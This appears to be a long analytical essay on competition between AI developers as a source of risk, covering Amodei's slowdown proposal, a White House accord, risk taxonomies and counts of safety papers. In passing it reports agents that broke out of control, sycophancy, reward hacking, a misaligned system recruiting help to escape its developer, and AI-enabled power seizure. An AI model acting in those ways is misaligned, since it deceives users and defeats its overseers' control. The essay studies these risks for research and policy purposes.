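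Amodei's account of Anthropic's purpose also responds to the counterfactual test. He claims that a careful company can reduce the risk from the whole industry by setting an example, which he calls a race to the top. Other companies adopt the safety techniques it publishes. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they rejected, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that a leader also speeds up the whole field.

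The ten-developer example shows how much depends on that trade-off. Suppose a new company enters with a 5% chance of causing a disaster, half the chance of each existing developer.

| Effect of the careful newcomer | Each of the ten others | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|---|
| It never enters | 10% | 65.1% |
| It enters and changes nobody | 10% | 66.9% |
| The others imitate some of its practices | 9% | 63.0% |
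| The others hurry to keep up | 11% | 70.4% |

The newcomer adds to the danger unless it lowers the other developers' risk. Lowering that risk from 10% to about 9.5% makes up for the newcomer's own, but a small influence in the wrong direction does more harm than its own systems do. Nobody has measured either effect, but Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic causes both, because it draws others into a race to build superintelligence as well as a race to improve safety. He considers even its best practices woefully inadequate.

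Other critics question Amodei's commercial position more than his reasoning. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial incentives make the dangers worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing it down. A slowdown that kept every company in its current place would benefit Anthropic as the leader.

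### Trump, Zuckerberg and the White House accord

Donald Trump rejected the proposal. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump replied "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto also quotes China's state-run Global Times, which called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development. Each government therefore had a public reason to doubt that the other would observe a slowdown.

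Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and cited his own company's decision to delay Muse. His argument has some support, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each delayed a model in 2026 without an agreement. But he can't show that companies will do this when the fault is harder to see or a rival is closer. OpenAI acted in August and September, after its agents had already broken out.

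On 29 September Trump and six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump described the accord as "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It provides some of the monitoring that Zwetsloot and Dafoe say collective restraint requires, but not the means to punish a company that breaks its promises.

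### Agreement or law

At a staff meeting in September, Altman had already raised the idea of a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Such a pact might be illegal. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

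On 30 November, the two companies published different answers within hours of each other. In OpenAI's essay, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and raise those limits as safety techniques improve. They suggested measuring AI progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next word. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that they did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the limits. OpenAI's chief scientist had also admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories.

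Amodei asked for a law under which government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models and could block their training or release. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. Brivael Le Pogam, an AI entrepreneur quoted by Freedom Bunker, objected that the regulator would become a single point of failure and that companies rich enough to employ many lawyers would end up writing the rules.

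Anthropic has unilaterally adopted a much shorter 14-day wait that exempts safety research. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate. He optimistically supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of full recursive self-improvement from the most dangerous capabilities. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, about the "extra year or two" that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the risk. These totals are upper limits on the delay, because a company can do other useful work while it waits.

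An American law would not slow Chinese developers. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead. On Häggström's assumption, the full set of waits would use up that whole lead unless China slowed too. Amodei proposes keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China while the two governments negotiate.

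## How do later lists of AI risks treat competition and structure?

Researchers who have listed AI risks since 2019 disagree about where competition belongs. Amodei's 2026 essay treats it as something that makes every AI risk worse, not as a risk in itself. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) is a research agenda about human extinction. Krueger later objected to the words "accident" and "misuse". *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini, Schulman and Steinhardt, 2021) revised and extended the 2016 list, which Schulman and Steinhardt had also worked on. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts harms to whole societies by who is accountable for them. Other lists include *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks and two other colleagues, 2023), Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025),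 and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by an expert panel led by Yoshua Bengio.

| List | Main headings | Where competition between developers appears |
|---|---|---|
| Critch and Krueger | Ways in which people could deploy an AI that humanity would not survive, and the social conditions behind them | "Unsafe development races" are one of the social conditions |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Robustness, monitoring, alignment, systemic safety | A reason to do the research, not one of the four problems |
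| *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* | Malicious use, AI race, organisational risks, rogue AIs | A heading of its own |
| Critch and Russell | Six types of harm, sorted by accountability | The driving force in a story about harm with no single author |
| *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* | Misuse, misalignment, mistakes, structural risks | Mostly in remarks on governance, outside the four areas |
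| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Malicious use, malfunctions, systemic risks | No heading of its own |

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* goes furthest towards treating competition as a category of risk. Its "AI race" heading covers rivalry that pushes companies and states to deploy unsafe systems or hand control to them. Its "organisational risks" heading covers accidents caused by human error and complex organisations, and Uber's lack of a safety manager would fit there. But one event can belong under several headings. The attack on Hugging Face involved agents that escaped control and an organisation that did not act on its own alarm, and it may also have involved a race.

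The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "systemic risks" to mean AI's effects on society, such as lost jobs and weaker human autonomy. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also wrote about how AI changes society, but they considered how society's rivalries change AI as well. The 2026 report has no heading for that second topic.

### Competition as a reason for research

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that economic incentives and regulation alone won't reliably produce safe AI. They cite Boeing, which pressured inspectors and, to keep up with competitors, made unsafe design choices in its 737 MAX airliner. Two crashes within five months killed 346 people. Rohin Shah had cited the same crashes in the argument over Krueger's post. Hendrycks and colleagues add that governments usually write strong safety rules only after a catastrophe, and that lobbying or fear of foreign rivals can delay the rules further.

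Competition is part of their case for safety research, but it is not one of their four research problems. Three of the four are robustness, which means building systems that withstand attacks and rare events; monitoring, which means detecting misuse and unexpected behaviour; and alignment, which means building systems that pursue human values, which are hard to specify.

Systemic safety sounds closest to the structural perspective, since it concerns the setting in which people handle AI. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that nuclear weapons were reliable during the Cold War, yet misunderstandings and political turbulence brought the world close to catastrophe. The two projects they propose are narrower than this example suggests. One uses machine learning to defend computers against attack, and the other uses it to help leaders forecast events and notice considerations they have missed.

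They chose these projects because they expected most of their readers to be technical researchers. They call policy work integral to safety and mention, as a possible later topic, machine learning that helps people cooperate. A better forecast might keep a government from escalating a crisis by mistake, but it would not remove a company's reason to release a product before its rival does.

### Harm with no single author

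Critch and Krueger looked for research problems that appear only when there are several developers or several AI systems. They describe the use of AI as delegation, in which people hand tasks to machines. Most technical work on AI safety had studied one person, or one group with a single aim, delegating to one system. They expected this situation not to last once anyone built a powerful system, for several reasons:

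- Outsiders would want a share of the control.
- The people who built the system might disagree about what to do with it.
- The developer could earn money by selling copies.
- Other research groups would try to reproduce it.

They call this the multiplicity thesis. It implies that a method for making one system obey one group would soon have to work among many groups and many systems.

Critch and Krueger do not predict how well people would cope. The Montreal Protocol gives some reason for optimism, since countries signed it only 14 years after scientists discovered that certain chemicals damage the ozone layer. The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 gives some reason for pessimism, since competing investors' trading programs interacted and sent American share prices plunging. Critch and Krueger recommend preparing for the pessimistic case, because preparation might prevent it.

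In one of their scenarios, the danger comes from the combined actions of two developers. Group A deploys a powerful system that lacks one ability it needs to become unstoppable. Group B publishes an algorithm for its own purposes, and A's system finds it and acquires the missing ability. In hindsight, the case fails Zwetsloot and Dafoe's counterfactual test, because either group could have prevented the disaster, A by not deploying or B by not publishing. But neither group could have seen the danger beforehand by examining only its own work.

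Critch and Krueger treat development races as an indirect cause. A race does not destroy anyone by itself, but it makes deployments like these more likely. This is similar to the essay's avalanche example, in which the slope matters more than the skier.

Critch and Russell sort harms with a decision tree. Its first question is whether one unified group, such as a company or an army, is mainly accountable for creating the technology. If not, they classify the harm as "diffusion of responsibility", citing the 2019 essay. If so, further questions about what the creators expected and intended lead to five other types: effects bigger than expected, effects worse than expected, wilful indifference, weapons made by criminals, and weapons made by states.

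The tree covers every possible case, but Critch and Russell admit that this alone is worth little. Sorting disasters by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month would also cover every case. They chose accountability because it suggests where to look for new risks and which policies might help. A later list, *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes their scheme as a classification by intent, which leaves out the tree's first question, whether any one group was responsible.

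Incentives affect more than the first type, diffusion of responsibility. To illustrate wilful indifference, Critch and Russell tell a story about a company whose automated A/B tests show that it gains users by causing problems that only its own tools can solve. Some employees complain, but the company keeps putting off changing a profitable strategy. The story does not count as the first type because one company is accountable, but the commercial incentive explains why the harm continues. OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o also rewarded a harmful behaviour, though OpenAI withdrew that model within days.

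### Google DeepMind's four areas

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* has 30 authors, including Dafoe and the first author, Rohin Shah, who had complained that the word "structural" lets people escape blame. The paper covers only severe harms, those large enough to do significant damage to humanity, which excludes fatal self-driving car crashes such as the Uber case.

They group risks by the kind of remedy each needs.

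| Area | What happens | Main driver | Example | Covered in detail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user tells an AI to cause harm, against the developer's intent | A hostile user | A hacker gets help with an attack on vital infrastructure | Yes |
| Misalignment | An AI causes harm that it knows the developer did not intend | A hostile AI | A system gives convincing answers that it knows are wrong | Yes |
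| Mistakes | An AI causes harm without knowing it | A complicated world | An agent overloads a power line because it does not know the line needs maintenance | No |
| Structural risks | Several people, organisations or AI systems interact, and no single one is at fault | Incentives and culture | People gradually hand political and economic control to AI | No |

An accident in the 2016 sense can fall under either misalignment or mistakes, depending on what the system "knows", a word the paper uses in a very broad sense. A system knows about a cause of its behaviour if the cause lies in the system or its training and the system could in principle predict it, even if it cannot put it into words. Flattery that a model learned because users approved of it is therefore misalignment, and the paper gives sycophancy as an example. If a cleaning robot ruins a carpet because nobody told it the carpet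 was delicate, that is a mistake.

Shah, Dafoe and their colleagues write that the four areas are "not a categorization", because they overlap and do not cover everything. As an example of overlap, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it escape from its developer's computers. Structural risk has its own heading in the paper, but a single event can have both structural and technical parts. The paper therefore falls somewhere between the two readings of the 2019 essay.

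The paper defines structural risk in two ways. Its summary restates the counterfactual test, so that definition excludes any harm that one person or system could have prevented. Its longer discussion defines structural risks as harms that no human or AI intends and that develop slowly enough for people, in principle, to have plenty of time to respond.

These definitions cover different cases. The flash crash probably meets the first, because the trading programs came from many companies, but not the second, because it wiped about a trillion dollars off share prices within minutes. One company's social app might slowly damage its users' friendships without anyone intending it. That harm would meet the second definition, but not the first if the company could have prevented it alone.

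The paper's examples of structural risk are almost all effects of AI on people and institutions. AI companions may distract people from real relationships, and AI may leave workers with less of a sense of achievement. Surveillance may help dictatorships last, and AI may make it easier to attack another country and deny it. The list does not include a race between developers.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* also discusses competition under headings other than structural risk. In its remarks on governance, it warns that restraint by some developers may achieve little if an incautious one races ahead, and cites Armstrong and colleagues' model. In its discussion of mistakes, it considers severe harm unlikely in general but more plausible in military uses, where pressure from rivals could lead an army to deploy AI despite the danger. The paper therefore retains the 2019 essay's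 claim that rivalry makes people deploy unsafe systems.

The paper leaves structural risks out of scope for three reasons. Each risk often needs its own approach. Developers are badly placed to address these risks because they often call for new norms or institutions. And people may have to decide politically what counts as a solution. Most harms from the many-developer, many-system problems that Critch and Krueger raised would also count as structural risks. The paper still calls governance "equally if not more important" than the technical half.

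These are good reasons for a technical plan to skip the effect of AI companions on friendship. They are weaker reasons to skip races, in which Google DeepMind itself competes. It can decide how long to test a model and when to release it, even though it cannot create an international regulator.

Competition also affects the parts of the plan that the paper does cover. The paper acknowledges that its measures against misuse need every leading developer to take part, because attackers can otherwise switch to a less secure model.

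### Does technical work reduce structural risk anyway?

Shah, Dafoe and their colleagues do not address structural risks directly, but they think some of their technical work will help with them. If developers knew how to align a model with any target they chose, governments could "regulate models to fuzzy specifications". For example, a law forbidding AI systems to manipulate customers would have little effect if nobody knew how to train a system to obey it.

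Hendrycks and colleagues had made a similar case in 2021. They expected that ready-made safety methods would let regulators set higher, more practical standards that interfere less with companies. They also thought research could make safe systems cheaper to build and so reduce the pressure to take shortcuts.

In the example of ten developers, a safety method that delayed releases did little to reduce the total risk when only three adopted it. A law could make all ten adopt it, but only after someone had invented the method.

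### Aligned systems that interact badly

Alignment research usually concerns one system and the people it serves. Critch and Russell argue that societies can still suffer when several systems interact, even if each one is aligned with the people it serves. Their longest story begins with software that helps managers make profitable decisions. It works so well that managers let it run their departments, and eventually whole companies. Companies that insist on keeping people in charge cannot match the prices of automated ones, so they fail.

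The automated companies prefer to trade with one another because they all respond quickly. In time, a group of them in materials, construction, freight and manufacturing can supply everything it needs without people. For years almost everyone benefits, because goods are cheap. The companies then begin to use up farmland, drinking water and even oxygen, but by then people depend on them too heavily to shut them down.

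A company that had refused to automate would have gone out of business without changing the outcome, so this story passes the counterfactual test more clearly than the Uber crash does. But the story is fiction, and poor alignment is partly to blame in it. The software learned its aims by copying business leaders, and even the companies' boards cannot tell whether it is serving people or just keeping them happy. With better tools for inspecting AI systems, the boards might have noticed the problem earlier, but no board could have stopped the whole group alone.

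The flash crash is a real but much smaller case of automated systems causing harm together, and people were able to reverse the damage. To catch slower and larger versions, Critch and Russell want institutions that monitor how automated systems behave together around the world, in addition to rules for individual systems. They also suggest that designers make each system account for how many copies of it are running. For example, a bot can reasonably send one person to Central Park for lunch, but the park will be ruined if a million copies give the same advice.

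### When a safer technology makes a race more dangerous

Competitors may respond to a safety improvement by taking more risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), studied this with a model of two states racing to deploy a technology such as an AI weapon. In each round a state can wait and perhaps learn more, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Choosing the most powerful version improves a state's chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt the rival as well. A state that fully masters the technology can deploy it without risk.

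As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the harm to a state is 0 if it wins, 1 if there is a disaster, and equal to its enmity (a number between 0 and 1) if it loses.

Suppose the two states are level, one step short of full mastery. Under the settings Stafford and colleagues use for their charts, the weaker version has a 45% chance of winning, a 5% chance of disaster and a 50% chance of failing harmlessly. The powerful version fails harmlessly only 5% of the time.

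In the model, with an enmity of 0.3, each state's expected loss is about 0.22 if both use the weaker version. A state that switches to the powerful version gets the first chance to win, so its expected loss is little more than its own chance of causing a disaster. It therefore switches once that chance falls below about 21%. With an enmity of 0.6, it switches once the chance falls below about 34%.

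| Chance that the powerful version causes a disaster | Overall risk of disaster, enmity 0.3 | Overall risk of disaster, enmity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 8.7% (both states use the weaker version) | 23.1% (both use the powerful version) |
| 16% | 16.8% (both use the powerful version) | 16.8% (both use the powerful version) |
| 8% | 8.4% (both use the powerful version) | 8.4% (both use the powerful version) |

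If engineers cut the danger of the powerful version from 22% to 16%, the overall risk between the moderate rivals almost doubles, because both states now think it worth using. *Safety Not Guaranteed* calls this effect risk compensation. The engineers would have to cut the danger to about 8% before the overall risk fell below its original level. Between the bitter rivals, who were already using the powerful version, every improvement reduces the risk.

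Stafford and colleagues prove this result for evenly matched states, when the weaker version carries little danger and is neither too good nor too bad at winning. They assume that both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster, and that they settle on the least dangerous pattern of behaviour that neither would want to abandon. Extensions of the model give much the same result with more than two states, with harm that falls only on the careless state, and with a technology that never becomes perfectly safe. They do not test the model against historical races.

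Stafford and colleagues mainly apply their analysis to autonomous weapons. Major armies have held back from weapons that choose targets without a human, partly because they fear terrible mistakes. Modest safety improvements might persuade them to go ahead while the danger is still large. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers sometimes wait to share a result until it makes a big difference, or work on the weaker version so that states have a reason to prefer it. They do not conclude that safety research is harmful.

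The model also complicates Armstrong and colleagues' finding that a close rival makes the leader less careful. When enmity is high and the trailing state has a real chance of winning with its current capabilities, it gambles. It becomes more cautious if it catches up, so a tie is safer than a gap. When enmity is moderate, or the trailing state is too far behind to have much hope, it waits, and a gap is safer. Sharing knowledge with a rival could therefore make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on how hostile the two sides are.

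This result qualifies the hope that safety research will ease the pressure on competitors. Such research does ease the pressure when the most powerful systems are already in use, or when the safety improvement is large. But when companies or states are holding back because a system is too dangerous, a modest improvement may remove their reason to wait.

### Whom does an aligned system obey?

Alignment methods could also help people who want to do harm, because they need an AI that follows their instructions. In the narrow technical sense, an AI is aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want, even if what they want is terrible. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, apply this to a future AI that far surpasses people at all intellectual work. If it is misaligned, it might take power from humanity, because power is useful for almost any goal. If it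 is aligned, the people who control it might use it to take power themselves, and if many people have such systems, any one of them could try.

They argue that many current alignment techniques, and the improvements they can foresee, plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. This is a judgement about how people would use the techniques, not a measurement. They also think researchers could, in principle, find alignment methods without this drawback, so they treat the trade-off as dependent on the method and the circumstances.

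The trade-off applies to Google DeepMind's claim about regulation. A method that can align a model with any target would help a government that wants honest chatbots, but also one that wants chatbots to spread its propaganda. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* proposes to prevent misuse by monitoring users and restricting access to dangerous abilities. However, it defines misuse as harm that a user causes against the developer's intent. If a company's leaders used their own obedient AI to seize power, that would not be misuse by this definition, and the AI would not be misaligned. The harm would not be structural by the paper's main definition either, because the leaders could have prevented it by behaving differently.

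Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that alignment must be combined with robustness, controls that limit what an AI can do even if it is misaligned, and "especially good governance".

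## Did the accident framing lead researchers to neglect competition and deployment incentives?

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung want good governance alongside alignment research. Whether researchers have paid enough attention to governance and incentives depends on how they have spent their time. The critique of the 2016 framing suggests both that AI safety researchers neglected failures caused by competition and commercial pressure, and that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* caused this neglect by leading them to think of safety as accident prevention. Researchers could have neglected these failures even if the 2016 paper had no part in it.

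To show that researchers neglected failures caused by competition and deployment incentives, one would have to compare the share of research on them with their share of the danger. A topic with 5% of the papers is neglected if it accounts for half of the danger, but not if it accounts for 1%. Nobody knows how much of the danger comes from competition. To show that the 2016 paper caused any neglect, one would also need evidence that researchers would have chosen other subjects without it.

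### Counting the papers

For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Each had an author at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI or one of six American universities. The researchers kept papers whose titles or abstracts contained words such as "safety", "privacy" or "evaluation". A language model then read those titles and abstracts, discarded papers that were not really about safety or reliability, and gave each of the remaining 1,178 one of eight labels, such as alignment or testing.

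They searched separately for words connected with high-stakes uses and risks, including medicine, finance, hiring, misinformation, persuasion, copyright and factual errors. After splitting credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, they found 67 company papers (4% of companies' output on generative AI) and 217 university papers (6% of universities' output). None covered addiction to AI systems or the relationships people form with them. Only four papers in the whole collection dealt with the moderation and filtering that companies rely on once a product is in use.

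These percentages are rough. Keyword searches pick up papers that have nothing to do with harm. Only 18% of the finance papers and 26% of the medical ones counted as safety research, so the 4% may include papers on topics such as predicting share prices from the news. The searches also miss papers that discuss a risk only in the main text. Strauss and colleagues name three OpenAI models as their classifier in different places and report no check of its labels against human readers. Two of their tables give different totals for company papers, which would make the company share either 4.4% or 5.3%.

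One of their results is hard to reconcile with the claim that the 2016 paper steered the field. Their keywords for behavioural risks include sycophancy, which led OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update, and reward hacking. The search found only 6 company papers and 16 university papers for these keywords. Either the keywords missed a lot of relevant work, or researchers were neglecting reward hacking, one of the five accident problems that the 2016 paper proposed for study.

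Research on deployment also differs from research on incentives. Someone who tests a medical chatbot is studying deployment, but may never ask why a hospital bought it before it was ready. Strauss and colleagues' label for post-deployment risks includes work on how commercial incentives shape AI products. Companies published little under this label throughout the period.

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) made a smaller count, mostly by hand, in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. They found 80 relevant papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted them by topic.

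| Topic | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better ways to train AI on human feedback | 31 |
| Understanding the internal workings of models | 19 |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 9 |
| Five smaller topics, such as honesty and power-seeking | 11 |
| Safety of several AI systems interacting | 0 |
| Control of systems that may be misaligned | 0 |

The count of zero for work on interacting systems (multi-agent safety) is too low. The search missed Melting Pot, DeepMind's set of tests for how well AI agents cooperate, because the titles lacked the right keywords. The count excluded some other DeepMind work because the first author worked elsewhere.

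Competition between companies could not have appeared in this table, because Delaney and colleagues count only research on "safe AI development", which they define as building systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale misuse or accident risks. They say that work on AI governance and on the surroundings in which AI operates may be valuable, but leave it for others to count. This is a reasonable limit for a survey of technical papers. But they also hope to help funders decide where to spend, and a funder who assumed the table covered all of AI safety would notice the lack of research on multi-agent safety but not any lack of research on competition.

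The newest count, in the 2026 post *How much of ML research is about AI safety* on the discussion forum LessWrong, used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers that three leading machine learning conferences had accepted since 2019. The model labelled 2,328 of them as AI safety, and safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Of the safety papers, 45 concerned multi-agent safety, 26 policy and governance, and 8 strategy and forecasting, or 3.4% in total. By comparison, 657 concerned the internal workings of models.

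Machine learning conferences are an odd place to look for studies of corporate incentives, though. The race model by Armstrong and colleagues appeared in the journal *AI & Society*, and Askell and colleagues wrote about competition in a report. The conference count omits reports, preprints and workshop papers, a limitation noted in the post. Strauss and colleagues cover more kinds of publication, but their eleven institutions do not include Oxford, where Dafoe ran his governance centre.

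The three counts agree well enough to show that machine learning researchers, inside and outside companies, have published very little on competition as a source of danger. They do not show this for everyone who works on AI risk. In 2018 Dafoe called the framing of risks as emerging from competing and cooperating actors "relatively neglected", and *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* makes the same complaint in 2026 about the organisations that build AI. Both judgements come from people who want more such work, and neither is supported by a count.

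### How far the accident framing spread

The idea that AI safety means preventing accidents caught on. Even Raji and Dobbe, who criticise the 2016 paper, define AI safety in their abstract as preventing failures caused by accidents. Delaney and colleagues list the 2016 paper among the seven main sources they used to divide the field into topics.

However, the same seven sources include Critch and Krueger's agenda and *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, which both discuss competition. Delaney and colleagues still limited their scope to accidents and misuse. They were counting technical work by companies, which explains that scope at least as well as the influence of one paper does.

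Policy writing offers a clearer test, because its readers have power over companies. Arnold and Toner (2021), in *AI Accidents*, wrote a brief for American policymakers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. The title and the whole approach come from the accident framing. They sort failures into three types:

- robustness failures, when unusual inputs make a system malfunction
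- specification failures, when a system pursues something slightly different from what its designer wanted
- assurance failures, when people cannot properly monitor or control a system

Most of the 2016 problems fit under these headings, but Arnold and Toner credit the headings to DeepMind's safety team. They cite the 2016 paper only once, to support the point that nobody can easily tell why AI systems act as they do.

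Arnold and Toner used the accident framing and still put competitive pressure first in their list of conditions that make accidents more likely, ahead of complexity, speed, distracted users and the use of one model in many places. They expect companies, armies and governments that fear falling behind to deploy faulty systems and cut corners on testing. Like Hendrycks and colleagues, they cite the Boeing 737 MAX as an example, though it contains no machine learning.

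Commercial pressure also appears in one of their invented accidents. A windstorm damages the sensors at a chemical plant, but the plant's AI system keeps reporting that it is safe to leave the vents open. Managers then start an unscheduled production run to fill an urgent customer order, and chlorine gas drifts towards the city. The faulty reading is a robustness problem, but there was gas to escape because of the customer's order.

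The accident framing may have had more effect on Arnold and Toner's remedies. They recommend sharing information about accidents, funding safety research, developing standards and tests, and cooperating with other countries. None of these would directly weaken a company's reason to hurry, though common standards could do so indirectly if a government made every competitor meet them. The brief shows that people could use the word "accident" and still see competition as a cause, but Arnold and Toner write less about how to address it.

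By 2022, *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* had also brought the critique into policy writing, so readers of that literature could choose from three categories within six years of the 2016 paper.

The accident framing is also older than the paper. Dafoe traces much of the early thinking about AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worried about a single superhuman system with the wrong goal. He cites their work from 2008 and 2014 and writes that this line of thought adopts the "lens of AI accident risks". Amodei and colleagues wrote about an office robot instead of a superhuman system, but they still looked for the danger inside one machine.

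Dafoe also notes that the same ideas can describe companies. He compares aligning AI with aligning business, where laws have to make the pursuit of profit serve the public. One of his examples, Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, resembles reward hacking. A researcher trained in accident research therefore already had some of the concepts needed to study incentives.

### How a framing could narrow research

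*AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) describes one way the accident framing might have done harm. In what the paper calls the framing trap, researchers set a boundary around the system they study and leave out whatever falls outside it, such as users, managers and customers. The 2016 paper includes a designer, an objective, training data and a robot in its analysis, but not the company that sells the robot.

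Yet *AI Development for the Public Interest* presents AI safety as an attempt to escape the narrow scope of ordinary machine learning research, which starts with the data and ends with a model that performs well on a test. Safety researchers widened that scope, though not always far enough, by asking what happens when the model is put to use. On this account, the narrowness comes from machine learning, and the 2016 paper reduced it a little.

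Two other papers describe the same tendency. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) finds that proposals for AI safety mostly concern a system's design, the conditions in which it operates, or the experience of its users. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) makes a similar complaint about the *International AI Safety Report*. These critiques are not independent, because Dobbe, who wrote the critique of the 2016 paper with Raji, also worked on *Hard Choices*, and *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* comes from a laboratory at Delft, his university.

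*Unsafe at any AUC* traces the habit of reaching for technical fixes to a general belief that technology's problems need more or better technology. If engineers everywhere have this habit, a 2016 paper is unlikely to have caused it. *Unsafe at any AUC* also recommends organisational measures, such as senior safety staff and rewards for employees who are stubbornly critical. Such rewards might have helped OpenAI when its testers felt that something was off about GPT-4o.

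### Commercial incentives

Strauss and colleagues blame the gap in deployment research on commercial incentives and the "x-risk" ideology, a preoccupation with AI that might destroy humanity. They repeat this explanation in the abstract of the peer-reviewed version, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2026), *Real-world gaps in AI governance research*. The ideology they describe is close to the accident framing because it locates the danger in the model itself. But they trace it to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, as Dafoe does, and they don't cite the 2016 paper.

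A company that studies how its chatbot manipulates customers may produce evidence for a lawsuit or a reason for new regulation, and detailed records of how people use its products are a liability. It therefore has commercial reasons to keep both the findings and the records to itself. Strauss and colleagues also cite a Financial Times report that Google DeepMind was publishing less of its research to keep its competitive edge.

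Delaney and colleagues examined these incentives topic by topic, asking whether each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. Training on human feedback began as a safety technique, but companies also had a commercial reason to pursue it because it made chatbots more helpful. Legal liability can discourage companies from deliberately building small deceptive models for study, because a court is more likely to find a company negligent when something goes wrong if it can be shown to have known about the danger.

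In discussing multi-agent safety, they argue that customers know which developer to blame when one system fails, but that responsibility is unclear when harm comes from several companies' systems interacting. A company therefore gains little reputation by preventing such harm, and governments have trouble writing rules for it. These risks are structural because they come from interactions between companies' systems, which is also why each company has little reason to study them.

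The 2016 problem whose solution sold products did best, which supports the commercial explanation. Training on human feedback is the main descendant of scalable oversight, and robustness research continues the work on distributional shift. These two topics account for 41 of the 80 company papers, while negative side effects and safe exploration have no category of their own in the table. If the 2016 list had steered the companies, all five problems should have done well. Part of the difference may be technical, because side effects and exploration matter more for robots than for the chatbots that companies were building by 2022.

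Commercial incentives do not explain everything. Universities don't have chatbot products to protect, yet only 6% of their papers on generative AI touched on the high-stakes areas, compared with 4% for companies. If fear of lawsuits were the main obstacle, the difference should be larger. Academic researchers did keep working on ethics and bias, which companies largely dropped. That work deals with harm from deployed systems, though safety researchers do not always count it as safety research.

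### Data and skills

Companies hold the records of how people use AI products, the incident reports and the results of internal tests. Academics mostly study incidents that reach the press or the few public collections of conversations. This could explain why universities published little about deployment even though they were free to.

Lack of data is a weaker explanation for the neglect of competition. Armstrong and colleagues studied competition using only mathematics, and Hill and Stein studied rushed science using a public archive of proteins. But finding out whether a rival's launch made a company skip a test requires that company's emails and schedules. Federal investigators, journalists and insiders provided such evidence about Uber and OpenAI, but even they did not settle the question.

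Researchers' skills and careers matter too. A machine learning researcher who wanted to study competition would have to learn economics or political science, and would then struggle to publish the results, because the conferences that count toward hiring and promotion favor papers with experiments. Amodei and colleagues' requirement that problems be ready for experiments is an example of this preference. Their readers already shared it, so it would probably have shaped research even without the paper.

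The conference figures fit this explanation. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 safety papers whose full text was available were connected to a dedicated safety organisation or funder. Most of the growth came from other machine learning researchers, who brought their usual methods.

### The governance field

Dafoe's answer to the neglect was to build a separate field. He finished a first draft of his agenda in July 2017, a year after the 2016 paper, and published it in August 2018. It divides all the work needed to build beneficial AI into AI safety and AI governance. Governance researchers would study the goals, incentives, training and time available to the people who build AI. The agenda includes a section on race dynamics. Dafoe advised researchers to specialise according to their skills and interests, much as Amodei had argued in 2016.

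The accident researchers had very likely heard of AI races, since they and the structural-risk critics knew each other. Dafoe thanks Amodei, Olah and Toner for their help with the agenda, and Toner later wrote about competitive pressure for policymakers. By 2024 Amodei and Dafoe both sat on the board of the Cooperative AI Foundation, a nonprofit that supports research on how AI systems can cooperate.

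Governance research has branched out since. Delaney and colleagues name two neighbouring areas that had their own literature by 2024: technical AI governance, which includes tools to stop thieves from copying dangerous models, and systemic AI safety, which the British government's AI Safety Institute had taken up. Work on competition also continued, at OpenAI in 2019 and in Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's 2022 race model.

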